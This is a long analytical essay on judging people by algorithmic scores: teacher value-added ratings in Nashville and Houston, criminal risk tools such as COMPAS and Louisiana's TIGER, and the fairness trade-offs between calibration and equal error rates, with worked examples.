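She made clear that she was not endorsing the policy. The state had slowly begun approving individual measures for some untested subjects, but the teachers alleged that Nashville was not using them. She thought it seemed "very unfair" to keep using school-wide scores where a better measure existed. Douglas Harris, an economist at Tulane University who has studied teacher evaluation, told Education Week (2015) that people widely regarded using school-wide scores as "blatantly unfair".

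The endorsement test gives a clearer answer here than in Washington. An art teacher might teach 200 of her school's 1,000 pupils. Her score would then be based entirely on subjects she doesn't teach and largely on pupils she has never taught. Even a perfectly accurate measure of the school's progress would be a poor measure of her work, because she is responsible for very little of that progress. Trauger compared the policy to the bonuses that companies pay when profits rise, but a company can pay those bonuses without telling each employee that the profit figure describes her own performance. Teachers could more easily endorse a bonus that is labelled as school-wide than a low personal rating that could delay tenure.

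The school-wide score had also been 5 in the two years when Wagner received bonuses of $2,000 and $1,000. If it was wrong to judge her by other people's pupils in the bad year, it was also wrong when she received the bonuses. The same reasoning applies to a defendant who benefits from a low COMPAS score.

Some teachers who did have individual scores may have faced a further burden. A 2015 study found that TVAAS rated Tennessee's mathematics teachers as more effective overall than its English teachers. Rubel and colleagues suspect that the model was biased, though they accept that the mathematics teachers might really have been better.

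### Houston and EVAAS

Houston tied teachers' jobs to scores more closely than Nashville did. From 2011 to 2015 the district rated teachers with EVAAS, a value-added model from the software company SAS, which also makes TVAAS. Pupil performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal for most of that time, and 30 per cent in 2014–15.

EVAAS compared the growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the difference could be off by chance. A score below −2 gave the teacher the lowest of five ratings. If the model was otherwise sound, about 2 per cent of exactly average teachers would get that rating by chance. An expert for the teachers pointed out that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 led to different ratings even though they do not differ in any meaningful way.

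In 2012 the district made low value-added growth one of its reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals on whether the district met that goal. In practice it removed between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers each year.

The details come from *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling by Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and showed it to neither the teachers nor the district. The district did not audit the scores. Teachers received a general explanation of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but they could not reproduce their scores from this information. Their expert, who had much more access to the code, could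 not reproduce the scores either.

A teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district explained that it would have to pay to run the whole analysis again, and the new run might change every other teacher's score. Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility". Because each score depended on the others, a teacher could not check her own score without the data behind all of them.

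Rubel and colleagues treat the fragility as evidence that EVAAS was unreliable. Smith's point was slightly different, because he was discussing whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly and set aside whether a correct score measures good teaching. The evidence showed that nobody in Houston could tell how common mistakes were, though Smith did not find that they were common. That uncertainty alone gives a teacher good reason to reject a high-stakes score. The case on relative burden is weaker. *The Plain Dealer* and StateImpact Ohio analysed Ohio's EVAAS results for 2011–12 and found that two-thirds of low-poverty districts had positive scores, while two-thirds of high-poverty districts had negative ones. As in Washington, the gap could reflect bias or real differences in teaching, and the data cover whole districts in another state.

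Officially, the scores in Houston only informed decisions made by people. The district said that a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor among others, but Smith thought "it beggars belief" that an officer would feel free to disregard it, given the district's official targets. The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors bring their classroom ratings into line with EVAAS. The district denied this, and the evidence did not settle the question. If the allegation was true, the ratings were no longer an independent check on the scores.

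#### What the court decided

The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. On 4 May 2017 Smith denied it on one claim and granted it on the others.

The surviving claim was procedural due process, which entitles teachers under contract to a fair chance to answer the case for dismissing them. Smith relied on a 1982 case in which a federal appeals court overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers for drug use. The government's laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. Houston's teachers could not check their scores either. Smith accepted that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by publishing its secrets, but said the remedy was to overturn the district's policy while keeping the secrets protected.

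The teachers lost on the other claims. They argued that EVAAS had no rational connection to good teaching, but Smith applied the same standard under which Wagner had lost and held that it allows governments "to use blunt tools". To their claim that the system was too vague to tell them how to keep their jobs, he replied that a rule can be clear even if it is unfair or prone to error. He also rejected their equal protection claim about the alignment of classroom ratings, which he did not regard as a way of classifying people.

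The ruling therefore did not declare value-added dismissal unconstitutional, and the surviving claim could still have failed at trial. The two sides settled in October, so there was no trial. The district agreed to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for firing teachers and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the ban lasts as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge her score, so it would not cover an open model that teachers could check. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

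### The case for the scores

Before the reforms, most American teachers received only occasional and superficial evaluations, and principals rated nearly all of them satisfactory. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) describes this history and reports that principals and districts still rated fewer than 1 per cent of teachers unsatisfactory under the new systems. A principal who approves of everyone will rarely fire a good teacher by mistake, but she leaves bad teaching to harm pupils, who have no say in who teaches them.

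There is also good evidence that value-added scores measure something real. In a few studies, researchers assigned teachers to classes at random, so that no one could give the easiest pupils to a favourite. Teachers with higher earlier scores still tended to get larger gains. The American Statistical Association notes that the correlations were generally below 0.5. Correlations of that size are compatible with a model that is noisy but unbiased. In the worked example, an unbiased one-year score would correlate with the next year's class results at only 0.47, because both contain noise. One of the Houston teachers' own experts accepted that there was fairly good evidence linking EVAAS scores to a teacher's real effect on test results.

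The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, whose research extends to pupils' earnings as adults, are among the best-known defenders of value-added measurement. Bleiberg and colleagues cite them among the researchers who have shown that teachers greatly affect a range of pupil outcomes. *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models* (2014), a reply by researchers in the field, argues that research had already largely resolved some of the association's concerns. If good teachers improve their pupils' lives years later, pupils' interest in having good teachers is a serious consideration to weigh against teachers' claim to job security.

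Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff studied IMPACT, and Bleiberg and colleagues count that research among several studies of large urban districts which suggest that rigorous evaluation can improve teaching and pupils' results. This is evidence in IMPACT's favour, but IMPACT also relies on observation, so any success doesn't show how much the value-added scores contributed.

### The case against using them to fire people

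Much of the research that supports the scores comes from places where little depended on them. The American Statistical Association warned that the relationships it found might not hold once jobs and pay were at stake. Teachers might spend more time on test preparation and less helping colleagues, and some schools might become hard to staff. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) also cautioned against using value-added models for high-stakes decisions about educators.

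Bleiberg and colleagues studied the reforms nationally. Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, introduced major changes to teacher evaluation. Because they did so in different years, the researchers could compare how pupils' outcomes changed in states that had started the reforms and states that had not. They found no average effect on test scores, high school graduation or college enrolment. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.009 in English.

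Those thresholds are low, but economists had also predicted small gains. Simulations suggested that dismissing 10 to 20 per cent of teachers in their first years, based on value-added scores, would raise achievement by about 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. The worked example gives a similar figure, since a gain of 0.21 in one class out of twenty averages about 0.01 across the district.

The average might still hide successes. The Hechinger Report, describing an earlier version of the study, wrote that pupils' results improved in about half a dozen states and fell in about as many. Chance would produce some variation like this even if no reform had worked. Bleiberg and colleagues found little evidence that the more rigorous designs did better, although a few states and districts they picked out afterwards as exemplary did seem to make progress.

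The study does not settle whether firing teachers by score would help pupils, because few teachers received the lowest rating and hardly any state dismissed many teachers for poor performance. It detected no average benefit from the reforms as a whole, even though schools were spending roughly $2 billion a year on evaluation. Teachers also reported less job satisfaction, autonomy and job security, without higher pay to make up for it.

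A teacher might reasonably accept some risk of mistaken dismissal if it clearly helped children and no safer method would do as well. Houston's policy fails even this lenient test because the district could have audited the scores and corrected mistakes. Washington's IMPACT system is a closer call because its teachers were also observed, and there is some evidence that the system worked. The worked example suggests that a single year's score is a poor reason to fire a teacher, though low scores over several years seem to justify observing her more closely and offering her training.

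### After the federal push

The reforms spread quickly because the federal government rewarded them. It offered grants to states that used pupils' results to evaluate teachers, and from 2011 it exempted states from parts of the No Child Left Behind Act if they agreed to do the same. Education Week (2017) reported that the number of states using student-growth data in evaluations, including Washington, DC, rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 by the end of 2015. At the peak, ineffective ratings made teachers eligible for dismissal in 28 states, according to Education Week (2015).

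The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 did not require states to evaluate teachers on test scores. By 2019 ten states and Washington, DC, had stopped requiring objective evidence of pupils' learning, while Alabama and Texas had started requiring it, according to THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo* (2019). An official in North Carolina, one of the ten, told Education Week (2019) that teachers had been too worried about being fired to use the growth data to improve. In New Mexico, a state court suspended all consequences of teachers' value-added scores until the state could prove that its system was reliable and fair, as Amrein-Beardsley, an expert witness for the Houston teachers, recounts in *New Mexico's Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston's Precedent-Setting Ruling*.

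The retreat was only partial. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), which favours growth measures, counts 21 states and Washington, DC, that do not require them in teacher evaluations, leaving 29 states that do. Not all growth measures are value-added models, and districts can use growth measures even where the state does not require them. But *Student Growth Models* (Mills, 2025) lists value-added models, including EVAAS, among the methods that states frequently use to evaluate teachers, rate schools or identify pupils who need help.

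Texas still includes pupils' growth in its evaluations but no longer requires a particular model. In a 2017 settlement with four teachers' associations, the state agreed to remove value-added data and three other measures from the compulsory list in its recommended appraisal system, according to one of the associations (Mitchell, 2017, *ATPE settles lawsuit over state's teacher evaluation system*). Under the settlement, districts must still appraise each teacher on the progress of her own pupils and cannot rely solely on growth across the school, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Agreement Affirms Key Components of Teacher Evaluations in Texas*. That rule would have prevented Wagner and Braeuner's problem. Some of the stakes now concern pay. Texas has a performance-pay programme, and in December 2026 it kept national certification as one route to a raise (Edison, 2026, *Texas keeps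 national certification included in teacher pay program*).

In Houston, tests now most visibly affect whole schools. The state replaced the district's elected board with appointed managers in 2023, after years of poor results at one high school. In August 2026 it gave the district a B overall and 14 of its campuses a D or an F, according to KERA News' *Texas schools see modest improvement in 2026 A-F ratings* (2026). Repeated failing grades can lead to a school's closure or a state takeover. Texas plans to replace its annual exam with three shorter ones in 2027–28, Seward (2026) reported in *STAAR scores are out*. A school's average covers many more pupils than a teacher's, so it is less noisy, but it can be just as biased against those who work with disadvantaged children.

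## Sentencing: being judged by the record of similar people

A defendant's risk score comes largely from what other people did, whereas a teacher's value-added score, though it may be noisy or biased, at least comes from her own pupils' test results. The software shows how often people with similar answers were arrested again, and an official treats that rate as an estimate for the defendant. Loomis objected to this unsuccessfully, claiming a right to an individualised sentence.

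The objection that risk scores fail to treat people as individuals can mean at least three things: that the score leaves out relevant facts about the defendant, that it counts things he did not choose (such as his parents' separation or a brother's arrest), or that it leads the court to punish him for crimes he has not committed. These complaints have different remedies, and replacing the software with a judge would not resolve all of them.

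### Building a risk score

Risk scores are older than electronic computers. The philosopher Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, traces them to a parole tool in Chicago in 1933, which sorted prisoners into nine groups using facts such as marital status, work history, previous arrests and behaviour in prison. The parole board saw the rearrest rate among past members of the prisoner's group. Later tools use more factors and better statistics, and some include facts that can change, such as current employment. Most still work in essentially the same way.

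Suppose a county has records of 10,000 people it released some years ago, including which of them the police arrested again within two years. Its analysts look for facts that were more common among the people who were rearrested, and give each fact points according to how strongly it was correlated with rearrest. The table uses invented point values to score two imaginary defendants.

| Fact about the defendant | Points | Dean | Carl |
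| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First arrest before 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Previous convictions | 1 each, up to 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No job when arrested | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent or sibling has been in prison | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lives where arrests are common | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Dean is 22 and works in a warehouse. The police arrested him once before, at 16, and this is his first conviction. Carl is 45, has three earlier convictions for burglary and lost his job last year. Both men score 6, although only one line of the table adds points to both scores. If 1,000 people in the county's records also scored 6, and the police rearrested 450 of them, the county will report a risk of 45 per cent for both men. That figure is the rearrest rate of those 1,000 people and does not measure any trait of Dean or Carl.

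The county must also decide which scores count as high risk. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that moving such a threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases another. If 6 counts as high, all 1,000 people get the label, including the 550 who have no new arrest. If high risk starts at 7, none of them get it, including the 450 whom the police rearrest. Past error rates are also a guide to future ones only if the new defendants resemble the old ones. And the records show arrests, not crimes, so they miss offenders whom the police never caught and include some innocent people whom the police arrested.

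### Facts that the score leaves out

Suppose Carl has just finished a drug treatment programme, which the county's form does not record. Of the 1,000 people with a score of 6, 250 had finished similar programmes, and the police rearrested 75 of them, or 30 per cent. Among the other 750 the rate was 50 per cent. The 45 per cent rate for all 1,000 people and the 30 per cent rate for those who finished treatment are both correct, and Carl belongs to both groups.

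The county could add a line for treatment. Jorgensen cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's point that statistics can make sentencing more personalised, because they let a court consider many more details than broad sentencing categories do. But each added detail leaves fewer records that match on every answer. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so 10,000 records would include fewer than ten people per combination on average. A points system avoids this problem by assuming that each fact adds the same amount whatever the other answers are, so it may work badly for people with unusual combinations of circumstances. Other facts, such as a recent stroke, may be so rare that nobody thinks of including them.

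All evidence about a person depends on generalisations about other people. A judge who expects Carl to do well because he has finished treatment is relying on what she knows about other people who finished treatment. A jury that believes an eyewitness is relying on the fact that people usually recognise a face they saw up close in good light. A critic might object that any inference from other people's behaviour, however much detail it uses, fails to treat Carl as an individual, but a court that accepted this objection would have no evidence left.

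The account given by Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, avoids this problem. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* is about racial classifications in American constitutional law, but its argument also applies to sentencing. Eidelson holds that a person's individuality matters because she can shape her own life, so treating her as an individual means taking due account of what her self-defining choices reveal about her. It never requires anyone to disregard true and relevant facts. His earlier paper, *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), also denies that treating people as individuals rules out generalising about them. On this account, the county wrongs Carl by ignoring his decision to get treatment, but comparing him with other people does not in itself wrong him.

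Some courts have been stricter. In *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), which Jorgensen discusses, a federal appeals court reviewed the sentence of a man convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. The trial court had estimated the total as eight times the amount he was carrying when caught, and the appeals court sent the case back. The prosecution then offered statistics on seizures from other smugglers arrested at the same airport. The appeals court rejected these too, because they "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically". A better objection is that other smugglers' loads are weak evidence of how much Shonubi carried, and his sentence was supposed to depend on that amount. The statistics' generality cannot itself rule them out if all evidence generalises.

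Jorgensen also argues that before we deliberately harm someone, our confidence that the harm is justified should be resilient, meaning that new information would be unlikely to overturn it. Carl's risk fell from 45 to 30 per cent when the county learned one more fact about him. A judge who knows that further facts could change the estimate this much has good reason to look for them before relying on it.

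This complaint gives some support to human control. Designers cannot include every fact that might matter on the form, but a judge can consider one that nobody anticipated. To do so, she needs to have and use the authority to depart from the score. If she reads only the six answers on the form, Carl is no better off than he would be with the software alone. The additional facts may also count against him, for example if he had told a cellmate which house he planned to burgle next.

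### Factors that people did not choose

Four of Dean's six points come from his age, his brother's imprisonment and the neighbourhood where he lives. None of Carl's do. If the county deleted those three lines, Dean's score would fall to 2 and Carl's would stay at 6.

Jorgensen interprets the right to individual treatment as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. In her view, other people's crimes do not weaken a person's claim against extra burdens, even if they all belong to the same demographic group. She therefore proposes that fairness allows courts and police to use a factor only if people can deliberately control it and have a real chance of avoiding it. The factor must also be public, and any unavoidable burdens must bring greater benefits to the people who bear them. The control condition excludes age, sex, race, income, education, neighbourhood and the arrest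 records of acquaintances.

Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, likewise argues that punishment should respond to how people behave when they have different options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them. She says that factors such as parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can raise a risk score. A defendant may therefore face a longer sentence partly because they were the victim of a crime.

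Eidelson's account does not support this complaint. If people with a brother in prison do have more arrests, the brother is a relevant fact about Dean, and respect for his individuality does not require the court to ignore it. But believing that Dean is at higher risk does not by itself entitle the court to imprison him for longer. Eidelson and Jorgensen could both be right, because Eidelson explains when a judgement about someone is disrespectful and Jorgensen asks who should bear the burden of acting on it.

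One objection is that deleting these lines makes the score less accurate. If 22-year-olds have many more arrests than 45-year-olds, a county that ignores age will detain more harmless people, release more dangerous ones, or both. Some of the harm falls on future victims, who did not choose their position either. Jorgensen accepts that a tool limited to permissible factors may not predict street crime well enough to be worth using. She thinks prediction is more promising for fraud and wage theft, where one offence can have many victims and the people under scrutiny are usually well off. Age raises a separate problem, because many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, whereas in the score it counts towards severity.

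It is also hard to tell which factors people control. Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* points out that COMPAS asks about friends and about how often a defendant feels discouraged. Someone who grew up in a poor area with bad schools is more likely to have friends with arrest records and more reason to feel discouraged, even though a person might seem able to change both. Dean's two remaining points have the same problem, since they come from an arrest at 16 in a neighbourhood where arrests are common. This is a good reason to doubt that any list of permissible factors will contain only things people control, but it doesn't justify keeping the worst factors, because a person has far more influence over whether he commits burglary than over whether his brother does.

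A court could try to avoid the issue by using scores only to shorten sentences. Jorgensen is wary of this too, because it would mostly benefit people without the marks of disadvantage. She accepts that it might still be an improvement, but worries that the public would lose interest in reform once the remaining burdens fell only on marginalised people.

The complaint about unchosen factors applies to judges as well as software. If a judge thinks that Dean will reoffend because his brother is in prison and he comes from a bad neighbourhood, Dean has the same complaint against her. The remedy is a rule about which facts anyone may count. Such a rule is easier to enforce on a published form than on a judge, because the county can delete a line from the form but cannot stop her from privately considering the same fact. The complaint therefore does not support human control, and may support using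 a simple formula that everyone can read.

### Punishing people for predicted crimes

Even if the county fixed both problems, so that its score included every relevant choice and nothing else, a defendant could still object that a court should sentence him for what he did, not for what he might do. Jorgensen quotes Ronald Dworkin, who thought it unjust to detain people because of statistical predictions, however accurate. She also quotes Antony Duff, who argues that we must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. She notes that Duff's presumption does not explain what is wrong with risk scores at sentencing, because by then the defendant has been convicted.

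Sabera thinks desert explains it. She defends negative retributivism, the view that courts may punish only the guilty, and never more than their crimes deserve. Suppose that a burglary deserves at most five years and that a court gives seven to every burglar with a score of 6. For every 100 burglars, this adds 200 years in prison. On the county's figures, 55 of them would not have been arrested again within two years of release, and they serve 110 of those years. But the extra time would be undeserved even if the police had been certain to rearrest all 100, because none of them has yet committed the second crime.

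The usual reply is that the law already locks people up to prevent harm, for instance by detaining dangerous suspects before trial. Sabera accepts preventive detention in rare cases, provided it responds to a person's own highly suspicious actions and not to his membership of a group. She adds that posing a grave threat can be a form of desert. This is less convincing, because someone with a dangerous infection poses a grave threat and deserves no punishment, yet we may be justified in isolating him. It seems better to treat prevention as a separate reason for confining people, one that requires strong evidence and a serious harm.

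Sabera would not allow that reason to extend a sentence even for a person at high risk of inciting genocide. Many people will find this hard to accept. But even someone who rejects her absolute rule can think that a 45 per cent chance of a new arrest, possibly for something minor, comes nowhere near justifying two more years in prison.

One compromise is to let desert set the range of sentences and let risk determine the sentence within it. If burglary deserves between three and five years, a court could give a low-risk burglar three and a high-risk burglar five, and neither would get more than he deserves. Sabera herself says that negative retributivism leaves room for some concern about the future. But she also holds that punishments should match the ranking of crimes by seriousness, and under this compromise two men who committed equally serious burglaries receive sentences two years apart.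 The court may call the shorter sentence leniency, but the man serving five years will reasonably ask why a forecast should add two years to his sentence.

A defendant who objects to being punished for predicted crimes could make the same objection to a judge who used no software and told him that she expected him to reoffend. Judges made such predictions long before they had risk scores. If punishing people for predicted crimes is wrong, the solution is to change what courts may aim at in sentencing, whether a judge or software makes the prediction.

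### Early release in Louisiana

Prediction is easier to defend in decisions that are meant to prevent crime. A probation service has to decide whom to visit most often, and a parole board whom it can safely release early. A prisoner the board turns down serves the sentence the court gave him for his crime, so if he deserved that sentence, the refusal does not punish him for a future crime.

Courts and prisons still use risk scores. Sabera wrote in 2025 that many American courts use COMPAS in bail and sentencing decisions, and Dancy reports that risk predictions inform sentencing, security classification and parole across the world. Louisiana has gone further than other states by allowing a score alone to end a prisoner's chance of parole.

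Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed the state's tool, TIGER, with a $1.75 million federal grant, to direct counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend. From 2018 the parole board could also consider the scores as decision support. A law that took effect in August 2024 abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after that date. Among people already in prison, it restricted parole to those rated low-risk, so refusing parole to prisoners with moderate or high scores became an automated decision.

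In April 2025, ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News described two men with the same score and similar records. Alonzo Allen went before the board in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked him whether the tool might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was sober and driving a truck. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible.

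Allen's success doesn't show that his score was wrong, since many people in a moderate-risk group never reoffend. TIGER mostly counts facts from before prison, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and nothing that a prisoner has done to rehabilitate himself. Alexander's parole violations, drinking and staying out after curfew, were his own choices. He is less clearly responsible for his work history, which probably suffered because he left school in fourth grade to help support his family. His strongest complaint is about what the comparison with Allen shows he lost, since nobody is now allowed to consider his treatment, his training or his wheelchair.

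Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally counted as part of a sentence. If so, taking that chance away later because of a score the prisoner cannot lower may unconstitutionally increase the prisoner's punishment.

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, argued that hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones, although the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. The state's figures also suggest that the earlier boards were not choosing badly. Over five years, 22.2 per cent of people released on parole reoffended, compared with 40.3 per cent of those who served their full sentences. Supervision may have helped the parolees, or the boards may have picked safer people, but either explanation supports holding hearings.

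The board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, down from 858 in the two years before, ProPublica later reported. The scores are only part of the reason. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, partly because prisoners now also need three years without a disciplinary offence, and partly because earlier reforms had already released many of the people who were easiest to parole. The board also became stricter. At its old approval rate, it would have released about 343 people from those 714 hearings. Landry has appointed five of its seven members, and every member of a panel must now agree to a release.

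Tyrone Charles got his hearing. He was serving 50 years for an armed robbery he committed at 20. At 53, he apologised to his victim and had an offer of help with housing and work. One member of the three-person panel, a former police chief whose detectives had investigated the robbery, voted against him, which kept him in prison. Louisiana's board may not release anyone with a moderate score, but it may still refuse someone with a low one. Jorgensen had warned against letting a high score decide the outcome against someone when a low score gives no protection, because the tool's errors then add to the biases of the people using it.

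## Unequal error rates between racial groups

An algorithm's mistakes can also harm one racial group more than another. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as risky about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool treated both races alike, because Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate. Both were roughly right about the numbers, but they disagreed about which numbers show that a score is unfair. Philosophers still disagree about this.

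### The figures from Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the scores to court and jail records to see whom the police had arrested for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They counted scores of 5 and above, which the company calls medium or high, as "higher risk".

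| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

The tool rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45 per cent. The rate for white defendants was 23 per cent. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom the tool had rated low risk, was 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants.

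Northpointe instead compared people with the same rating. Among defendants rated higher risk, police rearrested 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants, so a judge could draw nearly the same conclusion from the rating for either group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls this predictive parity and distinguishes it from calibration, which requires equal reoffending rates at each separate score. COMPAS was also approximately calibrated. A calibrated tool can still have a small gap between groups' reoffending rates within a broad band, because one group may have more 9s and 10s and the other more 5s and 6s.

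When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to get a false high rating. The gap therefore does not depend on the lower threshold for "higher risk" that some critics objected to. Longer criminal records do not fully explain it either. Chouldechova looked only at people who had no new arrest and found that, after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a higher-risk rating were still 1.72 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones.

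*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a mistake in a cut-off date in the data. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. This changes the share of people rated higher-risk who reoffend, but it hardly affects the error rates, because the false positive rate covers only people who were not rearrested and the false negative rate covers only people who were.

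### How both claims can be true

Suppose a tool labels people as high or low risk in two groups of 1,000. In each group, 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those labelled low risk do, so the labels mean the same thing in both. If 500 people in Group A reoffend and 300 in Group B do, the tool must have labelled 750 people in Group A high risk and 250 in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
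| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk, reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 50 | 150 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The tool gives the high-risk label to three times as many people in Group A as in Group B. In both groups, 40 per cent of the people with that label are harmless, meaning they will not reoffend, so the tool mislabels three times as many harmless people in Group A. Group A also has fewer harmless people to begin with, so a harmless person there is over four times as likely to get the label.

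Chouldechova expresses the relationship in an equation:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and v is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. For Group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 0.6. If v is the same in both groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The only exception is a tool whose high-risk label is never wrong, which makes v equal to 1 and both false positive rates zero. In Broward County the recorded base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so any realistic tool with predictive parity would have had unequal error rates.

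Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probability scores without a cut-off. Their three conditions are calibration, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for people who do not reoffend in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can approximately meet them only if one of those is approximately true.

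If scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who reoffend. In the example, the 500 reoffenders in Group A average 0.56, so their scores total 220 points less than 500. The scores of the group's 500 non-reoffenders must therefore total 220, an average of 0.44. In Group B, the reoffenders fall short by 180 points, so its 700 non-reoffenders average only 0.26. Even if reoffenders in both groups fell short by the same average amount, the group with the higher base rate would have more points spread over fewer non-reoffenders, giving them a higher average score.

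A county could make the error rates more equal, but this would create other problems. To lower Group A's false positive rate to 14 per cent without changing what the label means, the tool could label only about 179 people in that group high risk. About 229 fewer people who would not reoffend would be labelled high risk, but about 343 more people who go on to reoffend would be labelled low risk. Alternatively, the county could let the label mean different things for the two groups. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 30 per cent in each group, 70 per cent of the people labelled high risk in Group A would reoffend, compared with 50 per cent in Group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same label differently according to their group. Chouldechova still thinks it may sometimes be better to give up some predictive parity, since even small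 departures from it allow much more equal error rates.

### Do unequal error rates wrong anyone?

A court cannot determine from these results which kind of equality matters. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica said that the tool looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies than to the judges who use it. A judge wants to know how many people with a high score will reoffend. A defendant who would not reoffend may care more about how likely the tool was to give someone like him a high score.

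Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which people rated high risk get the maximum sentence in a range and everyone else gets the minimum. If the range were one to three years, the Broward error rates would make the average sentence about five months longer for Black defendants who do not reoffend than for white defendants who do not reoffend.

A group's false positive rate can fall while its treatment gets worse. Suppose the police arrest another 500 people from Group A over trivial matters, the tool labels them all low risk, and 20 per cent reoffend, as the label predicts. The group's false positive rate falls from 60 to 33 per cent, because 400 more people who do not reoffend now have a low-risk label. The same 300 people are still wrongly labelled high risk, and the police are treating the group worse.

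Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require equal error rates. He imagines giving people coins, each marked with its exact chance of landing heads, and then assigning the people at random to two rooms. In Room A, twelve people have coins with a 75 per cent chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5 per cent chance. In Room B, ten people have coins with a 60 per cent chance and ten have coins with a 40 per cent chance. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin whose marked chance is above 50 per cent.

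If the coins land exactly as often as their marks suggest, ten people in each room get heads. The false positive rate is 30 per cent in Room A and 40 per cent in Room B, and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent. The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, which is the coin's mark, and makes the best predictions possible. It makes more mistakes in Room B only because the coins there are closer to even. This fair algorithm violates all eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers except calibration, even though the base rates are equal.

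Hedden grants that race is not like being in a room, because racial groups have histories of oppression that affect both how people behave and what is in their records. But he needs only one fair algorithm with unequal error rates to show that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. His conclusion also covers only whether the predictions are unfair to people because of their group. The unfairness may lie in society or in how officials use predictions, and he thinks the best remedy may be to change those instead of the algorithm.

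One reply is that different kinds of prediction call for different standards. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper she wrote with three colleagues that takes this view. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari help to locate the disagreement with the principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal statistical chances of benefit or harm. If only actual reoffending could justify detention, all harmless defendants should face the same chance of detention, and unequal false positive rates would be unfair. If a high enough risk, judged on the available evidence, can justify detention, a harmless person with a worrying record is not in the same position as one with a clean record. Courts cannot observe future crimes, so they can apply only the second standard case by case. That does not make it fair to act on a worrying record if discrimination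 helped to produce it.

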